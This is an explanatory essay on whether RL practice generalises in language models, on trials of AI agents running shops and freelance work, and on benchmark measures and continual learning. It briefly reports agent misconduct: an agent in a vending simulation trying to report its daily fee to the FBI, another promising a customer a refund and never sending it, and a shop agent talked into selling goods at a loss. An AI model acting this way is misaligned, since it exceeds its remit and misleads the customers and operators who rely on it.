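Mechanize agrees with Amodei. Its *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* predicts that RL will generalise once it is scaled up to tens of thousands of years of task experience. It proposes getting that experience from "replication training", in which a model has to reproduce an existing piece of software. This could supply an enormous number of tasks, but good tests would still take a lot of engineering, and all of the tasks would be in software.

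### Why ability is jagged

People call an AI's ability jagged when it is uneven in ways that a person's usually isn't. In Reed's example, a model outscores Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but comes nowhere near practising law. One explanation is that the training data are uneven, and this is Reed's view. The other blames the learning method: LLMs may draw narrower lessons from their practice than a person would. Andrew Ng, in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, leans towards this second explanation. He points out that people generalise more widely than LLMs despite having read far less, perhaps through mechanisms that nobody yet understands. (Ng still expects rapid progress from piecemeal work.)

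Both explanations predict that a model will improve at a task when its developers add practice at that task, so such improvements are poor evidence for either. They differ on what happens to neighbouring tasks. If the data is the problem, broader practice with the same method should gradually fill the gaps in the model's abilities, but if the method is the problem, each improvement should stay limited to the task practised until somebody finds a better algorithm.

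Reed's and Patel's explanations overlap more than they seem to. Uneven data produce jagged ability only if practice in one area does little to improve related ones, so Reed's explanation also depends on weak transfer. Reed and Patel disagree about whether transfer would be weak for any learner or only for LLMs. Experiments on LLMs can't settle that, but they can measure how much practice carries over.

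### Training in one place and testing in another

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained a model with 7 billion weights in one of five simulated environments at a time and tested it in all five. The environments are a shopping website, a question-answering task with a search engine, a crafting game based on Minecraft, a household with chores, and a simple grid world. The table gives the change in score, in points out of 100, with the training environment in bold.

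| Trained in | Web shop | Search | Crafting | Household | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web shop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| Search | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| Crafting | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| Household | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 |
| Grid world | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** |

On average, practice raised the model's score by 41 points in the environment where it practised and by 3.4 points in other environments. The score rose in fifteen of the twenty transfers between environments. Practice carried over very well within a single environment. Training on easy shopping tasks raised the score on hard ones by 60 points.

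There were exceptions. Practice at searching helped the model more in the shop than at searching itself. Xi and colleagues put this down to a shared skill, since both tasks require the agent to write a good query and pick the relevant facts out of a long page. Practice in the grid world made the agent worse in the shop. The grid world lists the available actions at every step, and the agent came to rely on the list, so it did poorly in a shop that didn't provide one. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) looked for the features of an environment that help agents in unfamiliar domains. It recommends environments that give rich information about the current situation and require more planning. It also found that letting the model reason step by step during RL helps preserve generalisation.

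The model in Xi's experiment is small and dates from 2024. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues at Surge AI trained a much larger model, with 122 billion weights, using 363 long office tasks that involved spreadsheets, calendars, files and web pages. None of the tasks was in software engineering. The model's score rose from 10.0% to 27.5% on office tasks held back from training. It also rose from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of real software problems, and by 2.8 points on a test of command-line work.

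The model seems to have carried over general working habits. After training, it ran a formal test in 73.3% of its attempts at the software problems, up from 37.5%, and added an average of 112 lines, down from 416. In an office task from another benchmark, the untrained model defined a shop's conversion rate in a way that gave values above 100%. The trained model worked out the order of events and put the numerator and denominator in the right places.

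Still, this was a single training run, and some of the model's better habits may have come from imitation rather than RL. The model succeeded so rarely at first that Mehta and colleagues began by having it imitate 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6.

Training on mathematics gives a more mixed picture. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, one from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, on the same 48,000 problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. To explain this, the researchers suppose that a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out, and that RL mostly changes the choice. With one training problem $x$, one new problem $x'$ and two strategies, their result comes down to

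$$o_{\text{after}}(x') = o_{\text{before}}(x')\left[\frac{o_{\text{after}}(x)}{o_{\text{before}}(x)}\right]^{c}$$

where $o$ is the odds that the model picks the first strategy over the second, and $c$ measures how similar the two problems look to the model. Say the strategies are to use a formula and to try every case. If training moves the odds on $x$ from 1:1 to 9:1 in favour of the formula, and $c$ is 0.5, the odds on $x'$ triple. A model that used the formula there 40% of the time will now use it 67% of the time. That is good news if $x'$ needs the formula. If it needs the other strategy, the same training has cut the chance of choosing correctly from 60% to 33%.

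On this account, the similarity between tasks determines how much practice on one affects the other, but not whether the effect is helpful. The account also suggests caution in extrapolating trends. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 steps of training and extended them to step 350. The curves predicted the later mathematics scores well but were less reliable for coding and planning.

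*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published models with the models their developers had started RL from. All 20 had practised on competition mathematics, and nearly all of those with a published training mix had seen almost no physics. Sixteen of the 20 started from a model that rarely ran out of tokens before answering, and all 16 became more reliable at physics, which added about 3 points to their scores on average. So practice on mathematics helps modestly with a neighbouring subject.

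Amodei also says that practice on tasks with checkable answers already helps with tasks that have none. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found surprisingly strong transfer in the opposite direction. RL on ordinary chat prompts, scored by a model trained to judge answers, improved small models at mathematics and code nearly as much as RL on mathematics did. If so, much of the gain from either kind of training can't be new mathematical knowledge. But the paper calls transfer between the two kinds of task asymmetric, so this result doesn't by itself support Amodei's claim.

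Games might be an easy way to add variety to training because they come with rules and a score. In *Play to Generalize* (2025), a model with 7 billion weights that practised simple arcade games such as Snake got better at unfamiliar Atari games and at reasoning about images, and practising two games helped more than practising one. *STRATAGEM* (2026) cautions that a model can win through general reasoning or through tricks that work in only one game. It therefore gave extra reward for reasoning that looked abstract, and reports substantial gains in mathematics and code.

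### New ability or better aim

If RL only makes a model more likely to do what it could already do, practice can't take it far from its pretraining. Researchers test this by giving the model many tries. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem on 10% of tries and another on 1%. With 1,024 tries at each, it will almost certainly solve both. If RL raises the first rate to 80% and lowers the second to zero, the average score on one try rises from 5.5% to 40%, but with 1,024 tries the trained model solves only the first problem.

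Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in 2025 and concluded that RL makes a model more likely to find answers it could already reach, without giving it new ability. Later work has often agreed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examined 29 problems that a small model got right only after RL, and found that the original model could solve every one within 64 tries. Yang measured how much the 20 trained models gained on problems their starting models had failed in all eight tries, then subtracted the loss on problems the trained models failed in all eight. The net gain was at most 2.1 points on any test set. Of 144 physics problems that apparently only the trained model could solve, 3.5% held up on closer inspection.

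Other results suggest that training can extend what a model is able to solve. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites ProRL, a 2025 project whose model, after much longer training, reportedly solved problems that its base model had failed at even with extensive sampling. In *KARL* (2026), a search agent learned to answer questions that its base model had missed in all 16 tries, even though the researchers had removed those questions from the training set. Cheng and colleagues saw both gains and losses in one Qwen model. Mathematics training reduced the share of problems it could solve within 1,024 tries on most mathematics tests, but on BoxNet, a task at which it had rarely succeeded, that share rose from 34% to 51%.

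*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a plausible way to reconcile them, based on experiments in which the researchers controlled everything the model had learned. RL added ability when pretraining had covered the task only lightly and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. It added little when pretraining had already covered the task well, or when the problems were so hard that the model produced no successes to reinforce. However, someone told Barber and Denain that a model can become able to learn tasks with a pass rate of zero after it has trained on easier ones.

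Forecasters should not dismiss a higher success rate as a minor improvement. An ability that shows up once in a thousand tries is useful in mathematics, where a computer can pick out the success, but it would be of little use in running a bakery, because the owner can't open a thousand shops to find one that survives.

### How far the premise holds

Reed's premise is that models become good at what they practise. The evidence that practice improves performance on the practised task is now about as strong as any in this field, provided that the grader measures the right thing and the model sometimes succeeds. The premise is too strong if it means that models become good *only* at what they practise. In most of the cases tested in these experiments, practice on one task improved performance on another. For example, a model that practised office work became better at fixing software. But these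 gains were usually much smaller than those from direct practice, and in a few cases performance on the other task got worse.

These results may understate what leading models can do. Researchers outside the big laboratories can run controlled tests only on models they can train themselves, which are mostly small and get much less RL than leading models. The recent success of leading models at the card game Earthborne Rangers suggests that more carries over at the frontier, but it is hard to be sure because developers don't publish the list of tasks their models have practised. None of the experiments above directly tests Amodei's prediction that RL will generalise as pretraining did. A direct test would hold back one whole kind of work, train on ten other kinds, then a hundred, then a thousand, and check whether the score on the missing kind rises. Until somebody publishes results like that,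 the prediction is reasonable but has little direct support.

Even if Amodei is wrong and models have to learn one task at a time, progress need not be slow. Mechanize already automates part of the work of creating training tasks. A commenter on Patel's essay imagines thousands of copies of a model that find their own weaknesses at work, build environments to practice in, and train on them. Such a system might need a thousand times as much practice as a person and still learn a new job sooner. The commenter makes an exception for winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars.

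## How LLM agents do when they run shops, projects and whole jobs

Companies have handed several small shops over to AI agents since 2025. If the consultancy comparison is right, the agents should be much worse at running these shops than at talking about how to run them.

### Vending machines, a boutique and a café

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The model, under the name Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over chat, while staff from Anthropic's partner Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, did the physical work. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. Claude would surely have recommended taking the same offer in a business-school exam. The store lost money,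 and The Decoder reports that employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value.

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, gave Claudius customer-tracking software, and opened more machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared as this phase went on. Claudius was still easy to manipulate and unreliable on legal matters. It supported a contract to buy onions months later at a fixed price, until someone pointed out that the United States banned trading in onion futures in 1958. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the set-up during the same months, so nobody can tell which change made the business profitable. The customers also mattered. Andon Labs and Anthropic put a similar machine in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal, where people quickly manipulated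 the agent, according to Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

A simulation is easier to repeat. Andon Labs' Vending-Bench gives an agent $500 and a virtual vending machine with a daily fee, and lets it email suppliers and set prices over many simulated months. In the first version, from early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, against $844 for the one human who played. But its runs varied widely, and in one it tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. A second version lasts a simulated year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished it with about $8,000, compared with $5,500 for the previous leader, though it also promised a customer a refund and never sent it. The simulated customers buy according to rules that Andon Labs wrote, so a high score doesn't resolve Reed's doubt that anyone can simulate a real market.

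The trials of 2026 are larger. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and put an agent called Luna in charge, which runs on Anthropic's models, according to AI Directory. Luna chooses the products and sets the prices. It also advertised for staff, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and hired two full-time workers, according to Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (2026). A lead agent makes the decisions, and sub-agents handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics. Humans still greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), and Andon Labs formally employs them. Luna's best-known mistake was ordering too many candles, as reported in Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many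 Candles* (2026).

An Andon Labs agent called Mona runs a café in Stockholm. During the first week of ordering, Mona bought 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes were spoiling too fast. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf that customers can see and called it the Hall of Shame.

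Stories like the egg order are limited evidence that agents run shops badly. They come from the first weeks of each business, when a new human manager might over-order too, and journalists are more likely to report an absurd order than a sensible one. But the baristas also caught mistakes that an agent working alone might have kept making, so both shops test an agent together with sensible staff, which is a more favourable test than "AI-run" suggests.

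Agents may also be too agreeable for business. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold goods on people's behalf. One offered $3 for exactly 19 ping-pong balls because its owner had told it to buy itself a gift, and the seller's agent, also Claude, responded enthusiastically. A market where both sides are this agreeable isn't much of a test of negotiation, which Reed lists among the skills that have no public record to learn from.

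### Whole projects and single documents

A shop's profit depends on hundreds of decisions, so it can survive a silly order, but a freelancer's client can reject a whole job over one serious fault. An agent could therefore run a vending machine at a profit and still fail at most freelance work, which seems to be roughly where agents stood in mid-2026.

Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page describes a test of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each. The agent has to produce everything the client asked for. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators then compare the result with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work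 is at least as good as the professional's.

At the launch in October 2025, the best agent's rate was 2.5%, or about 6 projects. The Decoder lists later rates of 4.17% for Claude Opus 4.6, 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, and 16.1%, or about 39 projects, for Claude Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the last figure to July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then, so the July figure probably understates what agents can do now.

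Scores are much higher when the job is to produce one document. OpenAI's GDPval tests models on tasks such as writing a legal brief or building a spreadsheet, taken from 44 occupations, and gives them the files they need. Experienced professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In September 2025 they judged the best model's work at least as good as the expert's 48% of the time. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.4 reached 83% in March 2026.

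The tests behind the 83% and 16% figures also differ in length and medium, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that LLMs can write but can't carry out work. A model might understand what an architect's client wants but fail because it can't see that a staircase in its 3D design runs into a wall. Progress looks smoother on text alone. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings from experienced workers on how well models did over 6,000 text-based tasks. It found broad, steady gains and little sign of abilities jumping abruptly in narrow areas.

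Neither test involves joining an organisation. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both to go along with real usefulness, but warn that the tasks are so self-contained that even high scores would not mean an AI could take over a profession. Epoch AI, where Brand and Burnham work, has since run a test closer to a job, in which models do tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models have to find the relevant context themselves, and Epoch marks their work by the standard it applies to people. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. In an earlier attempt that February, AI had failed every task that one Epoch researcher set it.

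A score of 65% means that the models met about two-thirds of the points on the marking scheme, not that they could do two-thirds of the jobs. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, and none met the standard for an employee. The tax agents described earlier fell short in the same way.

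### How long a task an LLM can finish

The most widely quoted measure of progress is the 50% time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in twenty minutes. It doesn't measure how long the model can work unsupervised.

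METR pays skilled professionals to do its tasks, which are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the agent six times on each task. Longer tasks tend to be harder, so METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success to near-certain failure as tasks get longer:

$$P(\text{success}\mid t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

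Here $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. Fitting the model means finding the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed successes and failures most probable. At $t = h$ the exponent is zero, so the predicted chance of success is one half.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, a model from August 2025, a horizon of about 137 minutes. Let $\beta$ be 0.6, a round number chosen for illustration. For an eight-hour task, $\log_2(137/480)$ is about −1.8, so the exponent is about 1.1 and the chance of success is 25%. For the model to succeed 80% of the time, $\beta\log_2(h/t)$ must equal $\ln 4$, which gives a task length of about 28 minutes. So a model with a horizon of about two hours is only moderately dependable even on tasks a fifth as long.

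The 50% success rate is also an average over tasks. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would therefore fix only some of its failures.

Progress by this measure has exceeded informed expectations. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that the record would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this forecast was much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long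 and had often guessed how long a person would need to do them.

METR then added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, and published new results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would reach a working month in under eight months.

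Two statistical checks suggest that the trend is more trustworthy than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But if the people METR hired were systematically fast or slow, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that each doubling in task length adds the same difficulty. He found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If that is right, recent models have kept up the pace even over the harder range.

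A "working week" here means the time a task would take a new hire or freelance contractor with little background. Someone who has worked on a project for three years would do many of METR's tasks faster. The tasks are also cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. An agent with a week-long horizon is like a very good contractor in a few technical fields, which is closer to being a consultant than to running a firm.

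METR's new open-ended tasks measure some of the difference. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The staff design evaluations themselves, which makes them demanding judges, but they would also be the ones using the models' evaluations. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports.

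The widest gap between tests and work appears in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares extrapolations of METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google have published about their own employees' use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons for the same models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. In a separate comparison, the extrapolated frontier is 26.7 hours on September 1, or 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which implies that the estimate is about 12 minutes.

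But an 80% horizon is very sensitive to failures that have nothing to do with a task's length. If 15% of real requests fail however short they are, because the request is impossible or a crucial file is missing, success on the rest must reach 94% for the total to be 80%. On GPT-5's curve, that cuts the 80% horizon from 28 minutes to under 6, but the 50% horizon only from 137 minutes to 91. If 20% of requests fail in this way, no task is short enough to reach 80%. Impossible tasks, which Naam discusses as an objection, could account for much of the ratio without the models being any worse at the possible ones. Even so, an employer cares about the total success rate, and files do go missing in ordinary office work.

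### Code that passes its tests

Another reason Reed distrusts automatic scores is that human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. In SWE-bench Verified, a model writes patches (proposed code changes) for 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a program runs tests on them. Maintainers are the people who decide which patches a project accepts.

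METR (2026) published this finding in March. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing who had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a merge rate of 34% becomes a score of 50%. After this correction, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests. In relative terms, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

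Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of these cases. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would read the maintainer's comments and try again.

Reed suggests that developers can raise SWE-bench scores without increasing merge rates, which goes further than the study does. Merge rates also rose, though about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, and METR considers the evidence even for this difference weak. Among only the models that led at their release, the difference is 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

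OpenAI notes that the tests in such benchmarks also sometimes reject good solutions, because programmers wrote them to check one particular change. This seems to have mattered little in METR's sample, where maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one problem. The study's larger limitation is its age, since the models it tested date from mid-2024 to 2025. The closest thing to an update is Epoch AI's employee standard, which covers different work, and models from November 2026 still fall short of it.

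### Is the gap closing?

Agents improved fast on both GDPval's documents and the Remote Labor Index's projects, but their scores on projects were much lower. GDPval rose by 35 percentage points in half a year and the Remote Labor Index by 14 in nine months. Percentage points are misleading near the bottom of a scale, so odds give a better comparison. Over the same periods, the odds of matching professionals rose about fivefold on GDPval and seven and a half times on the Remote Labor Index, from about 1:39 to 1:5.2. If the odds on projects kept growing at the same rate, agents would match professionals on half of them by about March 2027, though this is a crude extrapolation from two points.

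There is no comparable series of scores for running a business. Claudius went from losing money to mostly making it within a year, while Luna and Mona took on harder businesses and made new kinds of mistakes. This is improvement, but no human manager has run the same shop on the same budget for comparison.

Better tools explain part of the improvement, and poor tools could explain part of the remaining shortfall, since an agent working through a clumsy interface may fail for reasons that have little to do with judgement. But this explanation is getting weaker as models get better at using ordinary computer programs. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests that skill, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while OpenAI's previous model scored 65.7% at 75 minutes. Better tools also wouldn't have corrected Mona's failure to recognise that canned tomatoes don't belong in a fresh sandwich.

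Because the trials last only a few weeks, they could understate or overstate how well agents would do over a longer period. An agent has little time to learn from experience, if it can do that at all, but it is also unlikely to face a bad winter, a tax inspection or a supplier's bankruptcy. A human manager would be expected to handle all of these and to get better at the job meanwhile.

LLM agents still seem to lack some ability, but it is becoming harder to say what it is. Mollick defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he calls the newest models "almost" that, and finds that their weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts. His definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. The results from METR and Epoch AI suggest that the missing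 ability is deciding what is worth doing and noticing what nobody mentioned, which are among the things firms pay managers to do.

### The dispute over slow adoption

Patel, in the December 2025 essay discussed earlier, thinks that blaming firms for being slow to use AI is an excuse, although many people believe the models are already good enough. He argues that an AI worker that matched a human one would be easier to take on than a person, because it could read all of a company's files in minutes and the company could copy it once it had learned the job. Firms hire people all the time without knowing in advance who will be good, and copying a proven model would avoid that risk. If models could do what knowledge workers do, he argues, firms would be spending trillions of dollars a year on them, and AI companies' revenue is nowhere near that.

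Amodei replied, in his February 2026 interview with Patel, that adoption can be faster than for any earlier technology and still take time. A large company needs its lawyers and security staff to approve a new system, and then it has to change how people work. The record so far fits this fairly well. Generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But people can start using a chatbot in a minute, while a business that lets one order stock first has to decide who pays if it orders too much.

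Patel's argument works well against the claim that today's models already equal human workers and only bureaucracy keeps them out. It works less well if missing ability and organizational obstacles both slow adoption. If a model can do 60% of an accountant's job, a firm can't simply hire it as an accountant. The firm has to split up the job, decide who checks which part, and keep somebody who can do the other 40%. A fully capable worker would need none of this, so the missing ability is one cause of slow adoption. Low revenue therefore shows that models lack some ability, but not how much, and a modest gain in ability could greatly increase their use.

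Slow adoption can't explain the test results. An agent can pass a project on the Remote Labor Index without any firm changing its habits, and Epoch AI was trying to automate its own work. OpenAI's employees have good reason to use OpenAI's models. Mona controlled the ordering from the start.

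## Can an LLM learn on the job?

A human manager who had ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove probably wouldn't do it again. An agent like Mona may also avoid repeating the mistake if a note about the stove is in its context window before the next order. But after a year the human would also be better at things that are hard to put in a note, such as guessing which supplier is about to run late. People call both kinds of improvement continual learning, which causes much of the disagreement about whether LLMs can do it.

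The term "continual learning" covers at least three things. The most modest is keeping information in the context window or in notes while the weights stay fixed. A more demanding version updates the weights periodically, as Cursor does with its coding model every few hours. The most ambitious is open-ended improvement over years, in which each thing the system learns helps it learn the next. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) lists tests of systems that change their weights alongside tests of systems that only edit their notes, so a claim of progress in continual learning may refer to either.

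Byrnes counts only open-ended growth as "real" continual learning and gives three criteria for it. The learner must acquire knowledge, meaning new ways of thinking about the world, as well as information about what has happened. It must have a huge capacity for learning, so that it can start from random weights and become an expert. It must also be able to discover things that nobody has shown it, as AlphaZero did in chess and humanity did in mathematics. Byrnes adds that no system of notes could replace the twenty years in which a 15-year-old grows into a world expert.

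### Imitating a learner

In a March 2026 post, Byrnes argued against the idea that a model trained to imitate the people who wrote the web's text would pick up their ability to learn on the job. His example was a much simpler learner than a person.

Suppose a deep Q network, a program from 2013 that learns Atari games by trial and error, starts playing Breakout with random weights and gets steadily better over a million updates. A transformer trains on a recording of this whole process, learning to predict each next move as an LLM learns to predict each next token. Its developers then freeze its weights and let it play. If the original network kept training, it could find tactics that aren't in the recording, but Byrnes expects that the transformer would not.

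To keep up, the imitator would have to reproduce the effect of millions of changes to another network's weights while its own weights stayed the same. Training picks the best predictor from among the things a transformer can compute. Byrnes thinks that a complete, different learning algorithm, running for millions of steps, is not realistically among them, so training finds only the closest approximation. An ideal imitator that could search through every possible program would eventually find the real algorithm, but no computer could run such an imitator. Running the learning algorithm itself is no longer imitation, but in practice it is the only way to find out what a large one does after millions of steps.

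Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. An LLM can imitate Joe today, and it can imitate Joe after a month of studying an established branch of mathematics, because the web has plenty of text by people at both stages. But it can't imitate Joe's learning well enough to follow him into a field that nobody has written about yet.

Byrnes accepts that an LLM can imitate a short stretch of learning. A commenter on the post described training a small network to imitate a standard method for choosing among buttons with random payouts. The network was trained on runs of 50 presses and kept learning correctly up to the hundredth. But that method stores only a count and an average for each button, whereas a deep Q network stores all its weights. A harder test would end the training data while the method being imitated was still improving, then check whether the imitator improved beyond that point.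 Byrnes read three papers that claim something similar and found no such result.

The argument seems sound for a model with frozen weights, but it doesn't apply to one that keeps training on its own experience.

### The missing linear algebra

Frozen weights might still be enough if an LLM could learn what it needs from its context window. Amodei has suggested that longer contexts might achieve much of this. Byrnes argues against the idea with a thought experiment in which a new LLM is trained without any data about linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) or anything that depends on it. The LLM is then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asked hard questions that the books don't answer. The test is whether it could build on the subject.

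Byrnes predicts that it could not. A sentence in such a textbook usually connects one unfamiliar concept to another, so it makes no sense to a reader who knows neither. A human student's brain changes as she studies, and after some weeks she can read the same sentence easily. The LLM's weights don't change, so it reads the books "with fresh eyes" each time it produces a token.

The design of a transformer makes this worry precise. Each token passes up through a stack of $L$ layers. At each layer, the network can also use what the layers below computed for earlier tokens, but nothing passes back down. If each layer counts as one step, the network can do at most $L$ steps in a row, each depending on the one before, before it outputs a token. If $L$ is 100 and understanding eigenvectors takes 150 such steps, the network can't complete them in time, however much it computes in parallel.

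Writing relaxes the limit, because each token that the model writes goes back in at the bottom of the stack:

$$\text{steps for one token} \le L, \qquad \text{steps over } T \text{ written tokens} \le L \times T$$

With 100 layers and 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the chain can be a million steps long. But each return to the bottom layer passes through a single token, which carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 17$ bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. If the top layer holds 8,000 numbers of 16 bits each, it contains 128,000 bits. The higher layers can still look up much of the earlier work, but the lowest layers get only the text, which is at most about 21 kilobytes for 10,000 tokens.

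An LLM generating text is rather like a relay of clerks who share one sheet of paper. Each clerk thinks for a minute, adds a word and goes home. The relay can carry out a very long calculation, but can it learn a subject that none of the clerks knows?

One commenter thought that it might. When a model writes a good explanation of a matrix, the network stores activations for that passage and can use them when processing later tokens. The commenter argued that these stored activations can do the same job as updated weights. Current models may be bad at this, but RL could train them to write explanations suited to their own early layers and to try another when one isn't helping. The process might be messy and inefficient, as the human discovery of linear algebra was.

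Byrnes replied that a model's notes are just more text. The textbooks already explain what a matrix is, and adding the model's own explanations only makes a longer textbook, which the model must again make sense of in one pass. Byrnes thinks no possible text could explain eigenvectors that quickly to a network that has never seen linear algebra. The commenter still thought such a text was plausible for a near-future LLM, but somewhat less than before.

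Both sides accept the limit of $L$ steps per token and agree that today's models would do badly. They disagree about whether any text could make a deep new concept usable within those steps. Byrnes's answer is probably too strong. A model can make progress without understanding eigenvectors in a single pass, as long as each pass gets the next small step right, and it can expand a definition into multiplications and additions it already knows. An LLM that hadn't learned linear algebra might therefore solve many textbook exercises, though slowly. It would have more trouble choosing which steps are worth taking. Mathematicians rely on a feel for the subject to make that choice, and the model would also need that feel to build on the subject.

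Nobody has run the experiment. Byrnes offers three pieces of indirect evidence: companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, LLMs do worst in unusual private codebases full of interlocking details, and mathematicians, as of March, credited LLMs with no new conceptual frames. We would also expect the first two if models could learn from context, but less efficiently than from training. The newest models' success at unfamiliar games shows that they can learn new rules without changing their weights, but these games have far fewer concepts that build on one another than linear algebra does.

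The same commenter also questioned how much this matters, since automating AI research may not require learning as deep as all of linear algebra. Many easy improvements remain, and the models already know the statistics and engineering involved. Byrnes doesn't deny this in the post, and warns readers not to conclude from it that LLMs could never reach superintelligence. A bakery manager's first year also involves hundreds of small lessons about ovens, staff and regular customers, few of which require a long series of new concepts that build on one another. For a job like that, the quality of existing methods for storing lessons matters more.

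### Notes, and why they disappoint

Notes take little compute, people can read and correct them, and deleting a note undoes its effect. Most of the "memory" in commercial chatbots works this way. But notes help only if the model writes down the right lesson and applies it at the right time.

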